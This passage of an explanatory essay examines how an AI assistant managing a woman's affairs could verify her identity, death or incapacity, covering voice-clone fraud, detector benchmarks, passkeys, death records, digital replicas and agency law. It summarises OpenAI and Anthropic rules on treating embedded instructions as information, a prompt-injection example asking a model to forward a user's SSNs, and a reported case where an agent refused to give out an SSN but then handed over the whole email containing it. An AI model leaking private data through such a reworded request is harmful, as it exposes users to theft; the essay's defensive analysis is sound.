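Maria might phone the assistant or appear on a video call. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) lists, among other frauds, the theft of $25 million from the British engineering firm Arup by video call. In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam until a video call showed the officer and several colleagues, who all looked and sounded right. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

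The employee was right to be suspicious and did check, but on a call that the fraudsters had set up. Contacting head office before the first transfer would have exposed the fraud.

Listening carefully is a weak defence. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played pairs of recordings to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When both were real recordings of one person, 69% of the answers were "same". When one was a clone of that person's voice, 59% were. A listener's "yes" is therefore slight evidence against a clone:

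P("same" | the real person) / P("same" | a clone) = 0.69 / 0.59 ≈ 1.17

Suppose a call was equally likely to come from Maria or a clone of her voice. If the assistant's provider had a person listen to it, and that person said it was Maria, the chance that it was her would rise from 50% to 54%. The test works better against someone who simply talks like her. Listeners judged pairs of different real speakers to be the same person 26% of the time, so the same answer would raise the chance to about 73%.

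Clones were even more convincing in an earlier experiment. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83% of trials and a different but similar voice in 11%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) adds that the listeners recognised recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

People who know Maria may do better than strangers, and in about 78% of the judgments in VIPBench the listener hadn't identified the speaker. But even people who know the speaker can miss a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

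Listeners also mistake real voices for fakes. In 2021, people who played an online listening game correctly identified 72.9% of fake recordings and 72.7% of real ones. When Müller and Choong repeated the game with 1,768 players and newer fakes, players identified 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real recordings. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, but the two rounds used different real recordings, which may explain part of the drop. If Maria phones to stop a payment, a listener as sceptical as these players would take her for a fake about a third of the time.

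Software can do far better, but the results vary widely. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on speech from ten recent generators. It reports the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes and reject real speech equally often. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 29%, and four scored 47% or higher. Saving the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's rate from 27% to 48%.

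Commercial detectors do much better on a test run by the company Podonos. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report its October results on 4,524 studio clips. Commercial systems classified between 71% and 99.9% of the clips correctly, while most downloadable ones did little better than guessing. All three authors work for Neural Defend, which ran its own detectors and submitted the answers. According to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Podonos keeps the correct labels private because vendors routinely report about 99% on their own test sets.

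Podonos has also prepared versions of the clips that simulate phone-line audio, but nobody has published results for them yet. Selvarajan and colleagues say the downloadable detectors did badly mainly because they were trained on older fakes. A detector that Maria's provider installs in 2027 and never updates will probably be useless well before 2037.

Small error rates matter a lot when fakes are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 calls from people claiming to be its customers, and 50 are fakes. Pindrop, a commercial system from the middle of the Podonos table, would catch 48 of the fakes at its test error rates, but it would also flag about 617 genuine callers. The leading system, at its own test error rates, would flag only about ten genuine callers. Because most of Pindrop's alarms would be false, it would be better to respond to one by calling the customer back than by refusing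 them.

Even a perfect detector would only show whether a machine produced the voice. It would accept Maria's sister because her voice is human, but reject Maria if she had lost her speech after a stroke and spoke through a device that copied her old voice.

### What each check proves, and who could pass it after her death

Maria can also prove her identity with something she knows or owns, or through other people. She could use a passkey, a private key that is stored on her phone or in an online account and signs a fresh challenge at each login. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake login page can't reuse it. Another option is a personhood credential, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024. An issuer gives each person one credential, and its holder can show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

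| Check | What passing it proves | How it can fail within ten years | Who else could pass after Maria's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Someone knows it | It leaks, or a thief resets it by email | Anyone with her notebook or email account |
| Passkey | Someone can unlock the device or account that holds it | She loses the phone and its backup | A relative who knows her phone's PIN |
| Fingerprint, face or voice | A sample resembles the one on file | Her voice and face age, and copies circulate | Someone with a good copy |
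| Shared secret | Someone knows the answer | She forgets it, or others learn it | Her siblings, or anyone who reads her diaries |
| Call back on a known number | Someone answers that phone | The phone company reassigns the number | Whoever has her phone or gets the number next |
| Several witnesses | They agree that it is Maria | They die, quarrel or lose touch with her | Nobody, unless the witnesses lie or someone fools them |
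| Personhood credential | The holder is a real person | The issuer closes or the credential expires | Any living person with a credential of their own |

Unlike the others, the personhood credential was never meant to show that the holder is Maria, so an impostor can pass with their own credential even while she is alive. It would be more useful for checking her witnesses. If five accounts vouch for her, credentials from one issuer can show that the accounts belong to five different people rather than one.

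Biometrics have a different weakness, because Maria's face and voice aren't secret and she can't replace her face as she could a leaked password. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that generates speech in a person's voice from a single photograph of their face. NIST's digital identity guidelines accept a biometric only together with a physical device. A body part may stop working as a key after its owner dies, but a recording of the person's voice sounds the same as before. In 2018, police officers in Florida pressed a dead man's finger to his phone at a funeral home, but the phone stayed locked.

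Shared secrets drawn from Maria's life are especially weak here, because her diaries probably contain most of them, and an impostor may be able to get them from the assistant, which has the diaries. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent supplied it, including the number and the bank details. Maria and the assistant would do better to agree on a phrase that appears nowhere else, with software storing only a hash of it where the language model can't read it.

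Using two checks is safer only if they fail for different reasons. The chance that an impostor passes both A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose an impostor has a 5% chance of passing the passkey check and a 5% chance of answering the callback. If the two are unrelated, the chance of passing both is 0.25%, or one in 400. But if Maria keeps the passkey on the phone that the assistant calls, a thief who can unlock that phone passes both, so the chance is still 5%, or one in 20.

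A better second check for the house would be to ask someone who has recently seen Maria in person. Her sister visits often, but has a reason to say yes if she wants to sell her own half. A friend or lawyer with nothing to gain would be a stronger witness. Maria should choose these people in advance and name them in the record, because an impostor could otherwise suggest their own.

Wang and colleagues also recommend continuous authentication, in which software monitors a person's behaviour for sudden changes. It might flag that "Maria" has started writing at 4 a.m. and asking about property prices. But bereavement or illness can change a person's habits just as abruptly, and an impostor with ten years of her messages can use a language model to imitate her style. A sudden change is therefore a reason for the assistant to check who is writing, but a check may still be needed when nothing seems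 unusual.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

A language model can't compare fingerprints or make a phone call unless its developer gives it the tools, so its training has to prepare it for claims it can't verify.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives no authority to quoted text, attachments or tool outputs unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If the source of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user to confirm it before doing anything that could do harm. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The model should do the harmless part of the task and ask whether the user wrote the rest.

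These rules work less well when the impostor is using Maria's own account. Under the Model Spec, a later message replaces an earlier one with the same level of authority, so "put the house on the market" would replace "never sell the house". OpenAI tells its models to check with the user if a request seems to conflict with what the user wants, but the assistant would be asking the account that sent the request, and the impostor would confirm the request.

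The company that runs the assistant can prevent this, because developer instructions outrank user instructions. A developer rule could require a call to a number on file before the assistant helps sell any property. Nobody could remove that rule by typing in Maria's account. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes to the guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, but mention no changes to the rules on authority.

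Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It tells Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in a user's message claims to come from the business that deployed Claude, Claude should normally give it only a user's level of trust. Claude can be less wary of text that asks it to be more careful, because the user could have asked for that anyway. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved, and check it against other information if the action is harmful or irreversible. Under that rule, a message from the accountant's agent that "Maria has agreed to sell" wouldn't be enough to go ahead with the sale.

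Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, and advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across the whole group. Suppose 1,000 long-standing accounts ask their assistants to sell a house that the owner once said never to sell. Most requests will come from owners who have changed their minds, but some will come from thieves or impatient heirs. Calling every owner before selling would take a few minutes of the genuine senders' time and could save some other owners' homes. If the request were to move the rent payment from the first of the month to the third, the same reasoning would favour doing it without a call.

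### When a digital replica speaks for the dead

Suppose Maria has died and her brother has built a digital replica from ten years of her messages and recordings. He asks it about the house, and it answers in her voice that the family should sell. Even if the voice is perfect and the brother is open about what he has made, so that nobody is trying to deceive the assistant, it still has to decide how much weight to give the replica's answer.

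An instruction is something a person does. Maria decided that nobody should sell the house, and she told the assistant so. The replica's answer is an estimate, calculated after her death, of what she would have said. If an old friend told the assistant "Maria would have wanted you to sell", nobody would record that as a decision by Maria. The replica's answer is the same kind of statement, phrased in the first person.

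A court in Arizona heard such a statement in May 2025, at the sentencing of a man who had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey after a traffic dispute. Pelkey's family played an openly AI-generated video in which a version of him spoke to the killer and expressed forgiveness. His sister had written the words, predicting what he would have said. She wasn't ready to forgive the man herself but believed that her brother would have.

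A replica's answers can also vary, so a person who wants a particular answer can keep asking. If Maria's replica recommends a sale one time in five, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of hearing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Changing the question, the settings or the choice of messages can have the same effect. The living Maria could also be inconsistent, but she could notice, explain herself and settle on a decision.

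There is still a good case for listening to the replica. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own answers about 81% of the time, so the simulations were roughly 85% as accurate as the people were. A replica of Maria could draw on thousands of remarks that no relative remembers, and it has nothing to gain from the sale, although the person running it may.

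The assistant could test the replica on decisions Maria made while alive. Suppose her executor holds back 50 yes-or-no decisions that left no trace in the replica's training material, and the replica gets 40 right. If it is equally reliable for both answers, its answer that she would have wanted the house sold multiplies the odds of that by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the assistant had put the chance at 10% because of her signed instruction, the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, and the chance rises to about 31%. That is enough reason for a human to recheck her later messages, but the instruction is still the better guide.

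Even this calculation may give the replica too much weight, because small everyday decisions are easier to predict than the sale of a family home, which Maria may never have discussed after the day she forbade it. The replica also contains no information beyond its source material and the model's general knowledge. If the assistant has already read the same messages, it shouldn't count the replica's answer as additional evidence, even though the answer is in Maria's voice. Two replicas built from the same messages aren't independent evidence either. The best use of a replica may be to point the executor to the messages behind its answer, so that people can read what Maria wrote.

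Maria's diaries would probably make the replica more accurate, but she asked the assistant to delete them when she died. The brother can't keep them to find out what she wanted without going against one of the few wishes she stated clearly.

While alive, Maria could have given the replica a role, for example by writing that the assistant should consult it about the house and let her sister decide. The replica's answer would then matter because Maria had asked for it, within whatever limits the law sets. Without such an instruction, its answer would only be a prediction of her wishes, and even a replica that was right 99% of the time couldn't give anyone the right to sell the house.

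If the brother connects the replica to Maria's account, its messages arrive in the user channel, where they look like hers and can replace her old instructions. If he gives it access to her signing key, its predictions will also pass the signature check. The provider should give any replica a separate, clearly labeled account with no power to instruct the assistant.

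## Finding out whether the person has died or lost capacity

A replica of Maria matters only if she is dead, and so far the assistant's only evidence of that is a cousin's email. Maria can refute the email with one authenticated message if she is alive, but she can't confirm her own death, so the assistant has to rely on other people's reports or on her silence. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* therefore calls proof of death strictly harder than proof that a living person controls a key.

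Her message has to be newly written, because an email she scheduled last year could arrive after her death. A fresh passkey login would rule out a scheduled email, but a relative who knows her phone's PIN could also log in. So if anyone has a reason to hide her death, somebody reliable should see her in person.

### What counts as evidence of death

| Evidence | Who supplies it | How it can mislead the assistant |
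|---|---|---|
| Death certificate | A registrar, usually after a doctor or coroner has certified the death | Someone has edited a scan, or it belongs to another woman with the same name |
| Government death record | An agency that collects reports from relatives, banks and other offices | A clerk typed the wrong number, or the report was false |
| Named witnesses | People Maria chose in advance | They lie, or all repeat one person's mistake |
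| Silence | Nobody | She is ill or travelling, or has lost her phone |

A certificate is the strongest of these if the assistant or its provider confirms it with the registry that issued it and checks that the date of birth matches. A scan attached to the cousin's email is only slightly better evidence than the email alone.

Government death records are mostly right. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of those records, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The Social Security Advisory Board's *Board Recommends Shifting Death Data Collection to Treasury* (2019) put the number of living people recorded as dead at about 8,000 a year. The SSA usually receives a little over 3 million death reports a year, CBS News reported in 2025. If the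 2025 records above that usual number were mostly overdue records of old deaths, the error rate for recent deaths could have been nearer 0.4%.

How far to trust a death entry also depends on the person's risk of dying. If errors are equally likely for everyone, a living American had roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance of being wrongly listed as dead in 2025. Someone with a 1% yearly risk of death is 270 times as likely to die as to be wrongly listed, so an entry for them would be right about 99.6% of the time. For a young adult with a 0.1% risk, that falls to about 96%.

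The SSA can wrongly declare the same person dead more than once, though. Social Security News' *Four Times?* (2026) quotes a local television report about Helen Cvik, a 94-year-old whom the SSA has declared dead four times since 2017, including twice in 2025. The latest error left her and her family with a $5,000 bill for insurance, prescriptions and care. Missing documentation could allow errors to recur. In 78 of the 175 corrections sampled in the inspector general's audit, staff hadn't documented why the SSA had recorded the death or why they had removed it, so colleagues would lack that information when another report arrived.

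Officials can also make false entries on purpose. In 2025 the government added living immigrants to the death database to pressure them to leave the country, according to City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025). Dozens of them went to local offices, which reinstated their Social Security numbers.

Stricter checks would prevent some errors but miss more real deaths. One set of automated checks at the SSA stopped wrong or duplicate information from about 773,000 reports, but also rejected about 702,000 valid reports from US states. As a result, an estimated 16,000 people kept receiving benefits after they died. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that Maria is alive.

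Other agencies and certified users such as banks and credit bureaus receive the SSA's death data. If Maria's bank, insurer and pension fund all write that she has died, they may all be relying on one mistaken entry in that data. The assistant should ask each of them where it got the information. It should also ask her relatives, who may all have heard the news from the cousin.

### How Google and Apple decide

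Google checks whether an account has gone unused. Its *About Inactive Account Manager* says it looks at sign-ins, recent account activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android devices. The user chooses how long the inactivity must last, up to 18 months according to Google's *Updating our inactive account policies*. Google warns the user before the time is up. After that, it can send chosen data to up to ten contacts, turn on an automatic email reply or delete the account. In *What happens after you've set up Google Inactive Account Manager*, Zeltser describes leaving a test account unused and getting the first warnings, by email and text message, a month before the deadline.

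In its email to the contacts, Google states only that the user "stopped using" the account. Google doesn't know why the person stopped, so the assistant shouldn't treat the email as proof of death. The tool can also miss a death. If the assistant signs in to Maria's Gmail every day, Google may count this as her activity and keep the account open for years after she dies. Any check-in meant to detect her death has to require something her software can't do for her.

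Apple relies on a death certificate. While alive, Maria names a Legacy Contact, who receives an access key. After her death, that person sends Apple the key and the certificate. Apple reviews the request and also emails Maria's account, which gives her a chance to object if she is still alive. If Apple approves the request, the original account stops working and the contact gets a new one, which Apple deletes after three years.

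Apple's *Legacy Contact security* explains why the company can't open the data on its own. Apple stores an encrypted packet, and the contact holds the access key to it. Neither the packet nor the access key alone reveals anything about the key that protects Maria's data. A stranger with a forged certificate would still need the access key, and her sister couldn't use the access key without a certificate that Apple accepts. The contact doesn't receive Maria's stored passwords or passkeys, so this route doesn't let anyone sign in elsewhere as her. But if she names several contacts, any one of them can permanently delete the data.

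Apple's method is unlikely to mistake a coma for a death, but it doesn't respond to a death that nobody reports. Google's method does, but it would also respond to a coma that outlasted the waiting period. Neither tool would be enough by itself to trigger the deletion of the diaries, whatever priority the law gives to choices users make in these tools.

### How long a silence has to last

Maria could give the assistant a dead-man's switch, which acts when a person stops checking in. Suppose it prompts her for a signed reply once a month. She has a 1% chance of dying in any year, or about 0.083% in any month, and while alive she misses 5% of check-ins at random. Now suppose she misses three in a row.

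If she died just before the first of them, she was certain to miss all three. If she is alive, the chance of three random misses is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The probability that she is dead is therefore

0.083 / (0.083 + 0.0125) ≈ 87%

This leaves out the much smaller chance that she missed one at random and then died. The larger problem is the assumption that each miss is independent of the others. A person in hospital misses several check-ins for the same reason, and so does one who has lost her phone. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each month that an absence begins which lasts for at least three check-ins. The probability becomes

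0.083 / (0.083 + 0.0125 + 0.5) ≈ 14%

The same silence now means that Maria is probably alive, because long absences are six times as common as deaths in this example and the two look the same after three months.

Waiting longer helps only if absences end. In the third column below, half of the remaining long absences end each month after the third check-in. The last column is the same, except that 5% of long absences never end, perhaps because Maria has dementia or has abandoned the service. Neither column includes deaths during an absence.

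| Check-ins missed in a row | Random misses only | With long absences | With some permanent absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 87% | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 57% | 50% |
| 12 | Over 99% | 99% | 76% |

A year of silence is convincing evidence of death in the third column but not in the last, where the probability of death would stay below 77% however long the assistant waited. The difference comes from a few absences that nobody can estimate well in advance. The probability also depends on the yearly risk of death. If Maria's risk rose to 5% as she aged, the probability that she had died after three misses would be 45%, or lower if her hospital stays also became more common.

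An assistant can learn more from a phone call than from several months of waiting. Suppose that if Maria is alive, her sister can confirm it 95% of the time, and that her sister never wrongly says she is alive. If the assistant calls after the third miss and the sister can't confirm that Maria is alive, the probability of death rises from 14% to about 76% the same day. In the third column, the probability reaches that level only after nearly eight months of silence.

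Maria can also announce absences in advance. Google lets people suspend an account during military service, a prison sentence or a pilgrimage. If she announced four-fifths of her long absences and the assistant paused its count each time, three unexplained misses would mean about a 43% chance that she had died. That is still far too low for acting on the diaries, given the harm a false report could do, but it is high enough to justify asking the people she named.

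### What British submarine commanders do when London goes silent

British nuclear submarines carry a letter of instruction from the prime minister that takes effect when the government appears to have been destroyed. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each submarine, as Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains. The reported options include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally and letting the commander decide.

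The prime minister's death alone isn't enough reason for a commander to open the letter. Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later worked on nuclear policy at the defence ministry, explains in *United Kingdom* that the prime minister can name deputies during a crisis to take over the decision if he or she dies. A commander who suspects that an attack has destroyed the government has to complete a long series of steps before reading the letter.

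The current steps are secret, but a 1983 government briefing describes those for the older Polaris submarines. After an obvious nuclear attack, or four hours without any naval communications from Britain, the commander opened a letter from the head of the fleet. That letter gave the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter, so after a silence the commander still had another check to make before any use of weapons.

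The best-known sign that Britain has survived is a BBC Radio 4 broadcast. The historian Peter Hennessy wrote that failing to pick up its morning news programme for a few days was regarded as the ultimate test. But WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) includes a BBC statement that its long-wave service was about to end because of ageing equipment and few listeners. Anyone relying on that signal alone would have heard silence for a harmless reason. Maria's check-ins could stop just as harmlessly if her email provider closed, so the December review should test at least two ways of reaching her.

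The letters lapse after the prime minister who wrote them leaves office, even though that person is usually still alive. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026 and held his first cabinet meeting on the 21st (Lawless, 2026, *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*). An outgoing prime minister's letters remain in effect until the new ones reach each submarine. The navy then destroys the old letters unopened. The defence ministry confirmed in July 2026 that it keeps no superseded letters (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

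A commander therefore doesn't have to choose between two prime ministers' instructions. But Maria's assistant keeps old versions, so it relies on the authorization log to tell which one is current. The log should also record the role in which she gave each instruction. If she told the assistant to pay a sports club's bills while she was the club's treasurer, that instruction should end when her successor takes over, even though Maria is alive and still has capacity.

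The assistant can call Maria, her sister and the registry before it does anything. This is a large advantage over the commander, who can't call home to ask whether anyone is alive, since a submarine on patrol has to stay hidden and so avoids transmitting.

### A protocol that weighs the evidence

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a design exercise published in August 2026, combines these kinds of evidence in one procedure. Visitors to its website draft wills for AI agents and test them in a simulation, but nobody has activated a will.

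The owner assigns a weight to each kind of evidence and sets the total needed. For example, Maria could give a certificate 4 points, each of three witnesses 1 point, and each six months of silence 1 point, and require 6 points. She also chooses what counts as death, since the last heartbeat, brain death and a court's declaration can fall on different dates. Once a claim has enough points, a challenge period begins, which is shorter when the evidence is stronger. If the period were 180 days divided by the points, a certificate and two witnesses would mean a 30-day wait. Adding a third witness and a year's silence would shorten it to 20 days.

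Letting the owner cancel a claim with one authenticated message, regardless of the points, would help someone like Helen Cvik. But this veto is only as reliable as the authentication. After Maria dies, a relative who has her signing key could keep sending signs of life and block every true report of her death.

The brother has a motive to hide her death, because he receives $900 a month as long as the assistant treats her as alive. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls this suppressed death. The paper presents a fictional technical standard dated 2035 and imagines how people would attack it. It also describes false death, in which attackers forge certificates or bribe witnesses to take a living owner's property, and induced death, in which someone kills the owner because the software will then pay out automatically.

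Their imagined defenders require several independent witnesses who each risk a deposit, and they delay transfers so that the owner has time to object. These measures work in the story, but each one brings back an institution, such as a registrar or a court, that blockchain designers had hoped to do without. But Maria has no reason to avoid registrars and courts, and they can investigate in ways that her assistant can't.

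*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* ends with a list of problems that its authors deliberately left unsolved:

- how to prove a death
- whether living people have consented to dealings that a dead person authorised
- whether the agent may speak as the dead person or only about them
- who owns memories that the dead person shared with others
- how to keep newer models faithful to a will that nobody can amend
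- who controls the assets of a dead person's agent
- who may revoke the agent's authority
- whether one protocol can suit different cultures' ways of treating the dead

The paper also lists three dangers that it doesn't claim to prevent. The design reduces the incentive to murder the owner but doesn't remove it, because any fund that pays out on a death rewards whoever causes it. The design can flag signs that someone is forcing the owner to check in, but it can't stop the coercion. It will also eventually declare some missing people dead while they are still alive.

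Maria can reduce the first danger by never telling the assistant to pay anyone when she dies. Her diary instruction already involves no payment, but someone who fears what the diaries contain could still gain from a false report of her death.

### When the person is alive but may not be able to decide

Suppose the cousin was wrong and Maria is alive but has had a stroke. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* would let guardians suspend the death claim. Suspending it would protect her from a false declaration of death, but the assistant would still need to know which decisions she has the capacity to make.

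An authenticated message from Maria shows that she is alive, but not that she still understands what she is signing. Even if she doesn't, she may be able to unlock her phone and sign "Sell the house", and the message would pass every check on its origin.

Capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. Maria may understand that she pays her brother's rent but be unable to follow a contract to sell a house. An infection can leave an older person confused for a few days before they recover fully. Someone with dementia may be clear in the morning and confused by evening. A surprising choice doesn't prove incapacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision alone doesn't show that they lack it.

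Who certifies incapacity depends on the place and on what Maria has arranged. Many US states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which covers documents that let someone else manage a person's property. If Maria's document takes effect only when she loses capacity, it can name the person who decides whether she has. Otherwise, a physician or, in some states, a licensed psychologist can certify in writing that an impairment prevents her from managing her property. The Act also treats a person as incapacitated if they are missing, detained or unable to return to the country, which a lawyer, judge or suitable government official can certify. A court can also decide whether someone has lost capacity after hearing medical evidence.

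In England and Wales, whoever needs a decision from a person often assesses that person's capacity to make it. For example, a doctor assesses whether a patient can consent to treatment, and a solicitor considers whether a client can give instructions for a sale. The Court of Protection settles disputes about capacity.

The assistant has no such role, but it may be the first to notice a change. Maria might ask the same question five times in a day or try to pay one bill twice. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a new medicine or someone else using her account. If she agreed in advance, the assistant could tell a person she chose, who could talk to her and suggest a medical assessment. Reporting her behaviour to relatives without her agreement would intrude on her privacy and could give them an excuse to take control of her affairs.

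Maria's sister might write that Maria can no longer decide anything, while Maria replies that she feels fine. The sister has an interest in selling the house, and Maria may be unaware of her own confusion, so the assistant shouldn't rely on either of them. It should ask for a written assessment from the person entitled to make one. That assessment should cover the decision in question and give a date for reassessment.

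Suppose a doctor certifies on 3 March that Maria can't currently decide about selling property and recommends another assessment in 90 days. The certificate doesn't show that she lacked capacity when she sent a message on 20 February, or that she can't ask the assistant to pause the rent. After 90 days, the assistant should ask for the new assessment before treating her as recovered or still incapable. Throughout this time, it should not delete the diaries, because she asked for them to be deleted when she dies and she is still alive.

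## When the law ends an instruction

The law can end an instruction even if it is genuine and its author never withdrew it. Most of the rules come from agency law, which governs one person acting for another. Judges developed them for brokers, employees and relatives, and how they apply to software is partly unsettled. It is easier to begin with a human bookkeeper who has the same instructions from Maria as the assistant does.

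In the United States, agency law is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises it. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so its summary isn't binding, but courts often follow it.

### How an agent's authority ends

Under the Restatement, an agent has authority to act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief must be based on what the principal has said or done. The bookkeeper must meet this test at each of the 120 rent payments, and four kinds of event can end the authority to pay.

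| Event | When authority ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation (section 3.10) | When the agent has notice of it | Maria writes that the payments should stop |
| Changed circumstances (3.09) | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree | The brother moves out |
| Loss of capacity (3.08) | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it | A judge rules that Maria can't manage her money |
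| Death (3.07) | When the agent has notice of it | The registry confirms that Maria has died |

Authority also ends on any date Maria and her agent have agreed. If the agent is a company, its authority normally ends when the company closes, and a replacement company would need its own permission from Maria.

In law, people have notice of a fact if they know it or have reason to know it. Suppose the bookkeeper told Maria to write to a certain address and then stopped reading the mail there. If she sent her withdrawal there, the bookkeeper would probably have notice of it and would have no authority to make the later payments.

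Maria can revoke the bookkeeper's authority even if she once agreed not to. The main exception is a power that protects someone else's claim. For example, Maria might borrow $20,000 from a friend and let the friend sell her shares if she doesn't repay. She couldn't cancel that power while she owed the money, and her death wouldn't end it. An assistant has no claim of its own on Maria's property, so this exception wouldn't preserve its authority.

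The rule on changed circumstances applies even when nobody sends a message. If the brother inherits a fortune, the bookkeeper may have to conclude that Maria wouldn't want to keep paying, and should at least ask her. A reasonable reading of her wishes can also fill gaps in an instruction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an office assistant whose employer says only that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75, and Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper could pay a small bank fee on top of the $900. But Maria named the sum, so the bookkeeper couldn't reasonably assume that she would pay $1,150.

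The rule on capacity ends an instruction less readily than many relatives would expect. The doctor's certificate about property sales wouldn't end the bookkeeper's authority to pay the rent, because it concerned a different decision and was neither permanent nor a court's finding. For a new instruction to sell the house, however, the Restatement requires that Maria have the capacity to make the sale herself when the agent makes it for her.

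### Payments after a death

Under older American law, an agent's authority ended the moment the person who granted it died, even if no one knew of the death. The best-known statement of this rule is the New York Court of Appeals' *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889). Paul Weber had gone abroad and left Hartwig with a power of attorney. After Weber died, Herbert Bridgman, who didn't know of the death, paid Hartwig about $2,071 to clear a mortgage that Weber had owned. Weber's widow sued on behalf of the estate, and the court held that the payment didn't bind the estate.

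The judges reasoned that "there can be no agent where there is no principal", and that anyone who deals with an agent takes the risk that the principal has died. They didn't need a rule that broad to decide the case, because Hartwig knew of the death and Bridgman, who had never dealt with him before, could have asked. But the rule they stated also covers an agent who, like Bridgman, didn't know of the death.

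The disagreement is about who should bear the loss when nobody could have known of the death. The old rule protects the heirs, who can't supervise an agent they may never have heard of, but under it a careful agent would need monthly proof that the principal was alive. The Restatement protects the agent until the agent has notice. Several states go further and protect anyone who lacked actual knowledge. Under section 2356 of the California Civil Code, an honest transaction with an agent binds the dead person's heirs if the other party didn't actually know of the death. Bridgman would probably have won there, even though Hartwig did know. The Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* also covers the agent, if the agent acted in good faith under a durable power of attorney.

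Suppose Maria dies on 28 May 2033, the cousin's email arrives on 25 June, and the registry confirms the death on 6 July. The bookkeeper makes three more payments. The last column assumes that the bookkeeper holds a durable power.

| Payment | What the bookkeeper has heard | *Weber* | Restatement | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Nothing | Unauthorised | Authorised | Binds the estate |
| 1 July | An email that nobody has checked | Unauthorised | Unauthorised if the email gave reason to know | Binds the estate if the bookkeeper acted in good faith |
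| 1 August | The registry's confirmation | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

The estate could challenge all $2,700 under *Weber*, but only the August payment is clearly unauthorised under the newer rules. Whether the July payment was authorised depends on what the email contained. A message with the date and place of the funeral gives the bookkeeper more reason to know of the death than one line from an unfamiliar address. A bookkeeper who left the email unopened to avoid learning the news would have trouble claiming good faith.

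### Powers of attorney and banks

Maria may also give her sister a power of attorney. At common law, such a power ended if Maria lost capacity, which is when she would need it most, but a durable power continues. If Maria lived in Utah, then under the Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), her sister could use a durable power while Maria was in a coma but would lose it when Maria died. A personal representative, meaning the executor or administrator in legal charge of the estate, would then have to take over.

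A power of attorney in Utah doesn't expire with age unless its terms set an end date. The official comment in the Colorado Code's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* (2021), which comes from the same uniform law as Utah's, explains that such a power doesn't become "stale". The judges in *Weber*, by contrast, had counted the age of Hartwig's document against Bridgman.

A newer power of attorney doesn't cancel an older one either, unless it expressly revokes the older one. In the comment's example, someone gives one agent broad powers over property and later gives another a narrow power to sign papers for an out-of-town sale. If the second power automatically cancelled the first, that person would remove the first agent by accident. Under OpenAI's rule for its models, by contrast, a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If Maria wants a new version of a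 document to replace the old one, she should say so in the new version.

She should also be careful about specifying one exclusive method of revoking a power, which Utah allows. If that method is a signature from her phone and a thief takes the phone, she may have no valid way to revoke the power. Without an exclusive method, any clear and convincing evidence of her intention is enough.

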